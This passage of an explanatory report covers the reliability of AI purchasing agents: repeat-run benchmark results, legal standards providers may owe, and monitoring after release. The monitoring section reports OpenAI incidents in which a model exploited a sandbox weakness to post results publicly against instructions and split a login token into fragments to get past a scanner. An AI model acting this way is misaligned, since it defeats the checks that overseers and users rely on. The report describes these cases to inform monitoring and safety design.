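GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are almost equally accurate on a single run, but Astra passed all 20 runs on more than twice as many tasks. This supports the Princeton group's view that a success rate doesn't measure reliability. If Opus 5's chance of success had been 66.5 percent on every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on fewer than one task in a thousand. It did so on nearly half, so most of its successes came from tasks it can do dependably.

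From GPT-5.2 to Astra, the success rate on a single run rose by 12 points, while the rate of success on all 20 runs roughly quadrupled, rising by 35 points. On these tasks, OpenAI's newer model improved far more in repeatability than in accuracy, which contradicts the Princeton group's general finding.

The findings only partly contradict each other. The business tasks resemble τ-bench, where the Princeton group had already found moderate gains. Li and colleagues also did not measure fault tolerance or stated confidence, and the figures for Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B show that not every recent model shares the improvement.

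Li and colleagues also found that many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records. A seller's confirmation email is therefore weak evidence that the agent did what the office manager wanted.

Coding tests give a less favourable picture of the newest models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a November test of programming tasks in unfamiliar software, gave each model five attempts at every task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks but on all five attempts for only 9, while Astra earned it at least once on 36 and every time on 15. A programmer who can check several attempts would prefer Opus 5.5, but Astra might be better for a customer who gets only one.

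Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score in the same test, varying by only 0.4 points between full runs of the benchmark, but it was the least consistent model on individual tasks. Its good and bad results cancelled out, so a provider that saw nearly the same total each time could easily conclude that the agent was dependable.

Other tests from October 2026 found similar gaps. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that one agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them on every repeat. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which covers video game programming, success fell by about 31 points when agents had to pass all five attempts instead of one.

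*OpenGameEval* also gives some evidence that capable models tend to be reliable. It ranked models by their success on single attempts and by how often they succeeded five times out of five, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). A provider that picks the most accurate model will therefore often get one of the more consistent ones, but it should still check, as the example of Astra and Kimi-K3 shows.

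An agent can also fail consistently. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, gave agents three attempts at each task. On a class of tasks labelled "divert", 11 of the 13 agents did not get a single task right all three times, and their failures recurred across attempts. If the purchasing agent always reads "A3 paper" as A4, the office manager will receive the wrong paper however often she repeats the request.

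The Princeton finding no longer holds for every new model. The best ones now repeat their successes much more often on structured business tasks. No published test has applied all twelve metrics to models released since May, so it is unclear whether these models have also become better at handling reworded requests or recognising when they are likely to fail.

### Limits of the measurements

A benchmark covers a small sample of what customers ask for, so a clean safety record on one can't rule out a rare disaster. The airline test's 26 tasks, run five times each, give 130 runs for each model. If an agent did something disastrous once in a thousand tasks, a test of that size would have only about a 12 percent chance of showing it.

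The safety results also depend on a language model, GPT-4o, which read the record of each run, judged whether the agent had broken a rule and scored the severity from 0 to 10. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this judge has reliability problems. They also chose how to convert the scores into weights. The judge was instructed to score the exposure of personal data between 6 and 8, and the conversion treats anything up to 8 as medium. A leak of customers' data therefore usually counts half as much as deleting a database. A provider that handles medical records might reasonably give the leak more weight than the deletion.

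Weighting consistency, robustness and predictability equally is another choice, as the group acknowledges. Good calibration raises the overall score, but it doesn't help a customer who never reads the agent's confidence ratings. Buyers would do better to look at the individual metrics that match their use.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a task a model can handle, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its best-known figure, the 50 percent time horizon, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Its 80 percent horizon is considerably shorter because success falls as tasks get longer. A model reported to do hours of work may therefore be dependable only on much shorter tasks.

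Even the 80 percent horizon allows one failure in five, far too many for an agent that spends money without asking. The horizons also don't measure consistency. A 50 percent success rate at two hours could mean that the model always completes the same half of such tasks, or that it has an even chance of completing each one. METR's tasks come mostly from software work, so they are a poor guide to how well an agent would buy stationery.

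None of these tests measures how often agents fail in real use. Pan and colleagues explain that a failure rate needs a measure of use as well as a count of failures, and illustrate this with self-driving cars tested on California's roads from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's cars left self-driving mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo drove so much further that Zoox's rate per thousand miles was about seven times higher. For agents, the equivalent of miles would be hours worked or tool calls made, and the survey found no public records that combine these with failures.

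The survey also proposes two dimensions that the Princeton group leaves out. Recoverability is how well people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and governability is how well they can audit and restrict the agent over time. Recoverability matters a great deal for purchases, because the practice loses nothing if the software company spots the second toner order within ten minutes and cancels it.

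Test results apply only to the system tested. The Princeton group ran each benchmark with one wrapper and warns that another might produce quite different results. Pan and colleagues recommend testing the exact combination of model, instructions and tools that customers will use, and retesting the affected parts after any change.

The software company could run such a test fairly cheaply by having the agent place 100 typical orders five times each on a copy of a seller's website. It should reword some of the requests and drop some of the seller's replies after the order has gone through. The company would then know how often its agent buys the wrong toner and how often it places a duplicate order.

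## The standard of reliability a provider owes

Suppose the software company runs that test and finds that its agent orders the wrong item 14 times in 1,000. Whether this breaches its duty to the architecture practice depends on the standard it owed: careful work, a promised success rate, the competence of a good human buyer, or a product without defects.

### Reasonable care and skill

Under the UK's Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982, a contract for services includes an unwritten promise that the supplier will use reasonable care and skill. According to a Mondaq guide to contracts for AI agents, a supplier keeps this promise if it developed the agent with reasonable care and skill by the prevailing standard in its industry. The promise doesn't guarantee that any particular order, or a certain share of orders, will be correct.

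The law judges many services by the care taken rather than the result, because good work can still end badly. A solicitor who prepares a case carefully and loses it has done what she promised. A court also has to judge an AI agent this way because the software has no legal duties of its own, so the court must ask how careful people were when they chose the model, connected the tools, wrote the instructions and tested the result.

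The office manager might object that she wanted someone to buy toner, not development work. If the software company had sent a clerk, the clerk's care over each order would have counted. Her objection is fair, because the customer gets a weaker promise when software replaces the clerk, even if the product page describes the same service.

The software company would breach the standard if it released the agent without testing it, or if it knew that page timeouts caused duplicate orders and did nothing about it. The practice would also have to prove that this carelessness caused its loss. Mondaq's guide describes this as difficult because an AI system may not behave the same way twice.

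Repeated runs might help prove that the company's carelessness caused the mistake. An expert could give the disputed request 100 times to the agent as sold and 100 times to a version that the company had properly tested and corrected. If the agent as sold chose the wrong cartridge 30 times and the corrected version only twice, the lack of testing and correction would account for about 28 of every 30 mistakes. An English court decides civil cases on what is more likely than not, so it might infer that the carelessness caused the disputed mistake. If the corrected version still failed 25 times, the practice would probably lose.

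### Good industry practice

Suppliers often exclude the statutory promise and substitute a duty to follow good industry practice. According to Mondaq, this usually means the skill, care and diligence that a capable and responsible organisation in the same industry would be expected to show. The guide suggests what it might include for agents:

- testing for invented facts before release
- safeguards against harmful behaviour
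- gradual deployment, starting with tightly restricted agents and clearly defined tasks
- detecting and logging incidents, and updating the model in response
- documenting known limitations for users

This list gives a customer specific things to check. If the software company had no record of incidents, the practice could point to the gap without explaining how a language model works. The standard also rises as techniques improve, so a provider that tested adequately in 2025 might fall short with the same tests in 2027.

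The weakness of this standard is that the industry sets it. Mondaq's guide acknowledges that agents still lack widely accepted norms. Since few providers publish their safety tests, a provider that did little could argue that it did no less than its competitors.

Courts don't have to accept the argument that other providers do the same, at least in negligence cases. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm off the New Jersey coast because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an available precaution. Unique reference numbers for orders are cheap and well known, so a provider would struggle to defend leaving them out by showing that others did too.

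### Service levels and performance guarantees

A service level is a measurable target that a supplier promises to meet over a stated period, with a remedy if it misses. Contracts for online software commonly promise availability, the share of time the service is running. Availability is a poor measure of an agent's reliability, because the purchasing agent could run all month and still order the wrong toner every day.

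Promises about the quality of an agent's work are much rarer, as suppliers' usual disclaimers suggest. According to Mondaq, the indemnities suppliers offer tend to cover specific matters such as intellectual property claims, not the damage an agent does. JPMorgan takes the same position towards its own clients, leaving them with the losses from its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French news report.

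A customer with bargaining power can still insist on a trial with agreed success criteria before it commits, tie a warranty or part of the price to results, and keep the right to leave without giving a reason. For a customer service agent, Mondaq's guide suggests measures such as customer satisfaction and stock management. These reflect what the business wants, but many things besides the agent affect them, so the parties may disagree about whether a poor result was due to the agent or to something else, such as the weather or a rival's sale.

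An error rate is easier to attribute to the agent, though one small customer can't measure it well. Suppose the software company promises that at least 98.6 percent of orders will be correct, which matches its test result, and the practice places 20 orders a month. A single mistake would lower that month's score to 95 percent. An agent that performed as promised would make at least one mistake in about a quarter of months (1 − 0.986²⁰), while an agent with twice the promised error rate would still have a perfect record in more than half of them (0.972²⁰). The company should therefore report the rate across all its customers, or on a fixed set of test orders that an outsider can rerun.

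The contract must also define an error. If only completed orders count, the agent can improve its score by declining every difficult order. If the company earns a fee for each completed order, it has a reason to let the agent complete doubtful ones. In an average, a wrong pack of envelopes also counts as much as a wrong $450 machine, so a good contract would set a separate, stricter target for expensive orders.

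With a guarantee, the practice could show a breach by counting errors, without having to prove carelessness. But the remedy is often a credit against the next bill, and 10 percent off a $40 subscription is $4. A provider that promises accuracy and offers only this remedy gives a useful signal about its product but very little compensation.

### The competence of a human agent

American law expects a person acting as someone's legal agent to show the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of that law, sets a higher standard for agents who claim special skill, so someone who offers to buy art as an expert must perform like one. Applied to AI providers, this rule would tie the standard to the declared capability, and a company that advertised a "robot lawyer" would owe the competence of a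 lawyer.

The rule would also give customers a simple remedy for overspending. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of an agent who may spend up to $100 on an overnight delivery. If the principal hasn't named a courier, the agent can reasonably choose one for $95 even though another charges $75. This is implied authority, the freedom an agent reasonably understands the task to require. If the agent spends $150 without authority, he must pay the extra $50.

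Software can't pay damages, so some person or company has to accept the agent's duties. Loyal Agents' *Agent Fiduciary Contract v0.2*, a December 2025 template that anyone may reuse, gives them to the provider, which is the legal agent and operates the software as a tool. The provider's main duty is to ensure that the software carries out the user's instructions within the authority she has given. It must also keep the software loyal to her, which rules out favouring products mainly because they benefit the provider. The remaining duties are care, obedience and disclosure. One term is a true service level, requiring the provider to end access within 60 seconds if the user revokes an authorisation.

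The contract is less clear about who pays for a wrong order. It makes the provider liable for actions that violate the contract, and the user liable for the consequences of actions she authorised. Both terms cover a $60 cartridge for the wrong printer, because the user authorised the order but the agent chose incompetently. If "the upstairs printer" was ambiguous, a third term would split the loss. A provider that adopted the template would do well to add that the duty of care takes priority, because the user's liability for authorised actions could otherwise cancel most of that duty.

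The template also requires the provider to let the user review and correct a transaction before it is final, and says that otherwise she may reject it under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states have adopted. That is a generous reading of the Act, which under certain conditions lets an individual undo her own mistake in dealing with another person's automated system. It doesn't plainly cover a mistake by her own agent, and a business such as the practice couldn't rely on this provision at all.

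### Whether software can meet those duties

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues that AI agents can't perform the duties of a legal agent. A provider that accepts those duties is promising that its software will behave as if it could perform them. The table lists the contract's terms alongside the paper's objections and the steps a provider could take.

| Duty | What the provider must ensure under the contract | Objection from Cheong and colleagues | What the provider can do |
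|---|---|---|---|
| Care | The agent works competently and flags doubts before an irreversible step | Results vary from run to run, and no profession has defined competent conduct for AI agents | Test the agent, state its error rate and withhold tasks it does badly |
| Disclosure | The user learns of conflicts of interest, relevant limits and important developments | A model's stated confidence and reasoning are unreliable, and it may misreport what it did | Report from order records and measure the limits by testing |
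| Obedience | The agent stays within its authority and explains any refusal | Agents miss instructions, obey harmful ones and can't reliably tell who is giving them | Check orders with a fixed program and verify users outside the model |

They cite an AI agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names, when it had removed them only from its stored memory file and the names were still in the current session. Another agent reset a whole mail server to delete one email. They also report that the amount of computing a model uses on the same coding task can vary thirtyfold between runs, so an agent can't tell its user in advance what a job will cost.

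Most of this applies to the software rather than the provider. A model's output may not reliably show whether it deleted the names, but the provider can check the database. The provider can't predict a job's exact cost, but it can set a ceiling and stop the job there. Cheong and colleagues themselves observe that when software replaces a human agent, the duty becomes "a design specification" that the principal or provider must implement in advance. They suggest that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk, and they don't conclude that providers should escape responsibility.

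Two parts of the objection do apply to the provider. The provider can't encode good judgment for situations it didn't foresee, so it will sometimes break a promise that the agent will always act as a prudent person would. It also has no settled baseline for competent conduct. A court can ask other brokers what a competent broker would have done, but a high benchmark score doesn't show what competent conduct is in a particular job. Reliability on structured business tasks has improved since the cited studies, though even the best models still sometimes fail at tasks they have completed before.

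The missing baseline is a smaller problem for simple work. Most people know that a competent office buyer checks which printer the office has and doesn't order twice because a web page was slow. The comparison gets harder when an agent works at a speed or scale no person could match. An agent with a clerk's error rate might repeat one misreading across 500 customers overnight, and it isn't obvious how a standard based on individual clerks would apply.

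Researchers have started to measure whether agents meet these duties. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for a user, translates five agency-law duties into events that a program can look for in the agent's log. For instance, an agent breaches loyalty if it commits the user to terms worse than her current limit, and obedience if it takes a binding step beyond its authority without asking. The test counts an outcome as a faithful success only if the result is right and the agent hasn't breached loyalty, authority or confidentiality. It reports the share of negotiations that end in a deal separately, because an agent can reach many deals by giving in.

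Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, doubt that courts should apply agency law directly to software, and recommend treating it as a specification of harms to avoid. Much of the enforcement would come from engineering, such as interfaces through which sellers' systems accept only certain kinds of request. This approach keeps the useful content of agency law's duties but leaves open who pays when the engineering fails, so it works better as a design guide than as a standard of liability.

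### The Reasonable Agent Standard

A provider could also owe a particular kind of design. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a Reasonable Agent Standard for developers, under which a court would judge an agent's interface and architecture instead of its outputs. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of joint activity, in which partners have plans that fit together, respond to each other and know what the other intends. An AI agent can look like such a partner without being one, and people then delegate too much to it. Yao would therefore require the software to enforce the conditions that human partners meet on their own.

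The standard has four requirements:

- **Confirmation:** before an action that is irreversible, financially significant, legally consequential or likely to affect third parties, the agent describes it and gets the user's approval.
- **Transparency:** when a person may rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, the interface shows sources, confidence and uncertainty.
- **Grounding:** during long or sensitive tasks, the system checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal.
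- **Logging:** whoever controls the records keeps prompts, tool calls and approvals in a form that reveals tampering. A court may hold missing logs against that company.

Yao illustrates the first requirement with a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

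Yao argues that the agent acted much like an independent contractor, choosing how to pursue the goal Heyneman had set. A request for meetings doesn't authorise a five-figure payment. If the company behind the agent set no spending cap or approval step, it may be liable for the omission. If the user knowingly gave the agent general power to make contracts, he may share the blame.

Yao prefers a standard based on an agent's design to one based on its outputs, because most judges and juries lack the machine learning expertise to decide whether an output was reasonable, but they can see whether an approval step exists. This makes the standard fairly easy to audit. It also suits tasks such as negotiation, where people may disagree for years about whether the result was good.

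It works much less well for an agent with good confirmation steps and poor judgment. Suppose a rival of the purchasing agent picks the wrong cartridge in one of every five orders. It shows a clear preview of each order, lists the pages it consulted, gives a confidence figure and keeps perfect logs. The office manager sees a $60 black cartridge with a long product code, doesn't know which code fits the upstairs printer, and clicks "approve". The agent appears to satisfy all four requirements, and her approval counts as evidence that she accepted the choice.

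Yao could answer that the agent should have shown its uncertainty or checked the cartridge against a list of the practice's printers. But poor judgment often comes with confidence, and the standard requires only that checks be proportionate, not that they succeed. Yao also concedes that approval fatigue could weaken the standard and that nobody has yet tested it on users or against court decisions.

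The argument about expertise is also weaker for a task like this one. A jury can count wrong cartridges without training in machine learning, and might find that easier than deciding whether a log is tamper-evident. When a result is easy to check, a court should consider it as well as the design. The Reasonable Agent Standard is more convincing as a minimum for high-risk steps, and it would have prevented most of Heyneman's problems.

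### A product free of defect

Product liability depends on whether a product is defective, not on how carefully it was made. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly extends it to software. Following a correction in May 2026, the Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the Directive covers software supplied as an online service and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own name is also a manufacturer.

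A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including how the provider presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable uses, its ability to learn after release, and the effect of other products people can be expected to use with it. An agent's tools and the websites it visits could therefore affect whether a court finds the agent defective.

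A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a provider isn't liable just because its agent runs on last year's model. The provider's statements about the agent can affect how much safety people are entitled to expect. But the provider can't exclude or limit its liability to the injured person by contract, so the $480 cap in the earlier example would have no effect on a claim under the Directive.

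The Directive is strict but narrow, because it covers only certain kinds of damage and only people can claim, not companies.

| What an agent does | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Orders food containing nuts for a user who has told it about her allergy, and she falls ill | Yes, personal injury |
| Deletes a family's photographs while clearing disk space | Yes, destruction of data not used for work |
| Deletes a freelance photographer's client pictures | No, data used for work |
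| Turns off the heating in an empty house, and a pipe bursts | Yes, damage to property not used exclusively for work |
| Spends $300 on tickets for the wrong concert | No, financial loss only |
| Orders the wrong toner for the architecture practice | No, financial loss, and the practice is not a natural person |

Damage is "covered" if it is of the right kind, but the claimant must still show a defect and a causal link. A provider can also reduce its liability if the claimant was partly at fault. Most of the harm a purchasing agent can cause is financial loss, so the Directive will rarely help the agent's customers. ActuIA makes the same point about agents in general.

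The Directive makes proof easier for people who can claim. Once a claimant has shown that her case is plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, which for an agent would include its trace and test results. If the provider doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. The malfunction presumption would probably apply to an agent that deletes a user's photographs when asked to remove duplicates.

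If the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes the causal link as well. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link, or both, if the claimant has shown that each point presumed is likely. The provider may rebut all these presumptions, but they still spare the claimant from having to explain why a system that behaves differently each time did what it did, a problem that defeats many contract claims.

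A provider isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time of release or while it still controlled the product. This defence matters especially for agents. Countries may depart from it to some extent. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence and that Germany will keep it, except for genetic engineering products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed easier conditions for the presumption in complex cases, which may conflict with the Directive.

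The new rules won't take effect in every member state at the same time. All of them had to adopt the rules by 9 December 2026, but less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany followed on 27 October. Ireland had published no draft law by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers. A claimant might therefore obtain records from the company that trained the agent's model, though that company can refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and its refusal doesn't create a presumption against the provider.

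British customers can't yet rely on a similar rule for software. The Law Commission, which advises on reform of the law in England and Wales, proposed one in October 2026. Legal 500 reports that the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and that the Commission expects to publish a final report late that year.

### Accuracy and robustness under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal duty of reliability, but only for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires providers to design these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, including those caused by people and other software. Providers can achieve it with backups and fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn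 after release, providers must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs distort its later results.

These duties require properties similar to the consistency and robustness that the Princeton group measures. The Act sets no figure, and the "appropriate" level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, so its provider would have to choose a measure of accuracy, reach a level it could defend and state that level in the instructions. The provider of an agent that buys stationery would not have these duties.

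The duties also start later than the Act first provided. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* reports that a regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

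Authorities enforce the Act mainly through fines and orders, which don't compensate anyone. The Act's accuracy rules may still help in private claims. If they count as mandatory safety requirements, breaking them could lead a court to presume a defect under the Product Liability Directive. Italy's decree of September 2026 goes further, giving people harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the responsible company's insurer.

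### Two toner mistakes under each standard

The differences between the standards are easiest to see in the two mistakes from the previous section: the cartridge for a printer the practice no longer owns, and the order the agent placed twice after a timeout.

| Standard | Wrong cartridge | Double order |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care and skill, or good industry practice | Breach only if careless development caused it | Probably a breach, because ordinary code prevents it |
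| Guaranteed accuracy rate | Breach only if total errors exceed the promised rate | The same, if the contract counts duplicates as errors |
| Competence of a human buyer | Probably a breach, because she would have checked the printer | Breach |
| Reasonable Agent Standard | Probably no breach, because a $60 order is not high-risk | Probably no breach, for the same reason |
| Product Liability Directive | No claim | No claim |
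| AI Act accuracy rules | Do not apply | Do not apply |

The two strictest public rules cover neither mistake, so the practice depends on its contract and on whatever standard of care a court applies. A single standard for the whole agent would also fit poorly, because the provider has much more control over one mistake than the other.

The provider should owe the correct result on steps that ordinary code can make dependable, such as placing an order only once or staying under $500, because the provider can test these steps thoroughly and the customer has no practical way to guard against their failure. For judgments, such as which cartridge the office manager means, the provider should owe the success rate it has declared, measured over enough orders to be meaningful. If it declares no rate, the competence of an ordinary human buyer is a reasonable substitute, at least for work that ordinary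 people do.

Providers might respond by declaring very low rates, or by describing their agents so vaguely that the agents' work can't be compared with a human's. A low rate would at least warn customers and lose the provider some sales. Vague descriptions are harder to deal with, but a court could discourage them by reading them in the customer's favour. The software company might also charge more than $40 a month for a promise it has to keep. The office manager could then compare the higher price with the cost of checking every order herself.

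## Monitoring an agent after release

The software company tested its purchasing agent on copies of sellers' websites, with one version of the model it rents. After release, sellers redesign their pages, customers ask for things the test didn't cover, and the model developer replaces the model. The agent could start choosing the wrong cartridge twice as often while the company's product page stayed the same. To keep its declaration true, the company has to continue checking the agent while customers use it.

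### What tests before release miss

A failure rare enough to escape a test can still happen often in use. If an agent confuses two sellers with similar names once in 2,000 orders, a test of 500 orders will probably miss this. But if the provider has 500 customers who each place 20 orders a month, it will happen about five times a month.

Tests also reflect what their designers expect an agent to do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that the company built to work alone for long periods. Staff asked it to take part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then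 posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, and OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed the new behaviour. The company paused access to the model.

IMDA therefore recommends a gradual rollout in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which it revised in mid-2026 after comments from more than 60 companies. An organisation might start with experienced users, a few trusted tools, or systems where a mistake would do little harm. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, took all three approaches when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. It gave them only to its own employees, barred them from connecting to outside tool servers, and kept them away from critical systems. It is now extending them to developers in other agencies and plans to include contractors later.

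The software company could similarly give a new version to 25 customers for a month, with a limit of $100 an order. Those customers would place about 500 orders, so the company would probably not discover the confusion between sellers during that month either. A gradual rollout mainly limits the damage from faults the company has yet to find, and the company still has to watch for them after every customer has the new version.

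### What a trace must record

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a risk framework from GovTech, distinguishes three ways an agent system can fail: the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions. If the practice receives the wrong cartridge, the agent may have misread the request, hidden text on the seller's page may have misled it, or the seller's search may have returned the wrong product. Each cause needs a different repair, so a trace should contain enough to tell the causes apart. The table shows what a trace might contain for one toner order.

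| Entry | Example | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Black toner for the upstairs printer", typed at 9:02 | What the office manager asked for |
| Versions | The model, standing instructions and tools in use that day | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Information retrieved | Past orders, and the seller's page as the agent received it | Whether the agent relied on old data or hidden text |
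| Tool calls and replies | Order sent at 9:04, no reply, sent again at 9:05 | Why the seller received two orders |
| Checks and approvals | $60 total passed the spending check, no approval needed | Whether the safeguards worked |
| Outcome | The seller's confirmation, and any later return | Whether the practice got what it needed |

A model's written reasoning may not show what led to its choice, but it can still contain clues. For example, the reasoning of OpenAI's long-running model explicitly described an attempt to get around a security check. A provider should keep the reasoning but rely on the records of what the agent retrieved, sent and paid for.

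IMDA advises organisations to prevent anyone from deleting the records of an agent's failures. The agent should not be able to edit them either. Even a complete trace covers only the provider's side. An August 2026 opinion piece in Observer points out that when agents from several companies work in a chain, each company may log its own actions while nobody records what passed between them. The software company can close part of this gap by storing an exact copy of each order it sends, along with the seller's reply.

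### Which signals raise an alert

Providers can't read every trace, so they need software that picks out the ones that matter. IMDA describes three methods: fixed thresholds, statistical tools that look for unusual behaviour, and other agents that monitor the first one. It also recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each alert. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones should halt the agent until a person has reviewed them. The rules for the purchasing agent might be as follows.

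| Signal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to one seller within 24 hours | Total above $500 | Hold the order that crosses the line and ask the office manager |
| Failed calls to a seller's website | More than 5 in 10 minutes | Stop the task and list it for an engineer the next working day |
| Attempt to buy gift cards or open an account | One attempt | Stop the agent, withdraw its credentials and call the engineer on duty |
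| Wrong items reported by all customers | 53 or more in a week | Halt updates, retest, and return to the earlier version if the test confirms the fault |

The $500 rule applies to each seller's daily total, so it catches the agent when it splits the $1,900 toner purchase into four orders of $475. The first order goes through. The second would bring the day's total to $950, so the software holds it and asks the office manager. It will also ask her unnecessarily when she buys $300 of paper and $250 of ink from the same seller on one day. The agent could still get past the rule by using two sellers or waiting until the next day. Adding up all sellers over a week would catch both workarounds but interrupt her more often.

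The alert threshold of 53 mistakes a week comes from the declared error rate. The company's customers place about 2,500 orders a week, so at 14 wrong items in 1,000 it should expect about 35 mistakes. Chance typically moves that number up or down by about 6, and the threshold is three times that far above 35. An agent that performs as declared would set off the alert by chance only about once in eight years. If the error rate doubled to 28 in 1,000, the company could expect 70 mistakes a week and would have a 98 percent chance of noticing within a week.

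This calculation assumes that customers report every wrong item. If they report only half, a doubled error rate produces about 35 reports, and the alert almost never goes off. The company would have to set the threshold near 30 instead. It can estimate how many mistakes go unreported by checking a random sample of orders itself.

### Watching the whole sequence

Alerts on single actions miss harm that builds up over several steps, since each step could look acceptable alone. In another of OpenAI's examples, a model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the command because it contained a login token. The model then split the token into two fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner didn't detect it.

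OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the entire sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases of misbehavior, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity.

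OpenAI evaluated its own system and published no detection rate. Its severity ratings are also open to question. One of the missed actions was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which did no damage because it timed out. A provider should rate a near miss like this by the damage it would have done if it had finished, because a similar command may not time out.

The Chinese technology company Tencent uses a narrower form of monitoring in its coding agent CodeBuddy, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. A developer can approve a type of command in advance, such as downloading documentation. If a later command looks similar but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

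False alarms limit how sensitive any monitor can be. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of the purchasing agent's 10,000 monthly orders, it produces about 100 false alarms. If there are also five real problems and it catches them all, fewer than one alert in twenty is genuine, and reviewers will soon stop looking closely. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

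### Who can stop the agent

An alert is of little use unless someone has the power to act on it. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for businesses written with the consultancy Capgemini, recommends naming an on-call owner for each agent. The organisation must be able to pause the agent, withdraw its access and reverse its work quickly, and it should rehearse this before release. It should also have an accountable risk owner who approves any expansion of the agent's powers.

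The office manager should be able to stop her own agent at any time, and the software company should be able to stop it for everyone. Who may restart it should depend on the alert. The office manager can release an order held under the $500 rule because she knows whether she wanted both the paper and the ink. If the agent tries to buy gift cards, the company should investigate before anyone restarts it, because she can't tell whether hidden text has taken control of it.

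IMDA suggests that the software should refuse an action when the approval system fails or no supervisor can be reached. This works for a toner order, which can wait. Where a sudden stop could cause harm, as with an agent that schedules hospital treatment, the deployer needs a fallback, such as staff who can take over. The World Economic Forum adds that retiring an agent requires withdrawing its credentials. If the practice cancels its subscription, the agent should no longer be able to log in to the practice's accounts with sellers.

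### When to retest, correct and notify

IMDA lists four kinds of event that should trigger a review: technical changes such as a new model or tool, changes in the agent's surroundings, worsening performance, and new legal requirements. For the software company, these could be a model update, a seller's new website, a high weekly count of wrong items, or a new consumer law. IMDA would allow a lighter review for minor changes, such as refined instructions, but would require a full one for a new model or greater autonomy.

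Lighter review of small changes is risky because even a short addition to the instructions, such as "prefer the cheapest option", could lead the agent to buy cartridges that fit no printer in the office. Rerunning an automated test takes little effort, so the company should do it after every change and reduce only the meetings and paperwork for small ones. It should also rerun the test every month, in case the model has changed without notice. The World Economic Forum recommends tying each test result to the exact version tested.

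The company has to decide when a new result differs enough to matter. If the agent chose 14 wrong items in its original 1,000 test orders and 17 after an update, chance could easily explain the difference. If it chose 30, the company should assume the agent has got worse. It could return to the old model, if the developer still offers it, or stop the agent from ordering cartridges until it has fixed the fault. If it does neither, it must put the new error rate on the product page and tell its customers. Good traces would also let it write to those who have bought cartridges since the update and may still have the wrong ones.

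Each failure should also become a new test. OpenAI built evaluations from the incidents with its long-running model and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in use.

### What the AI Act requires

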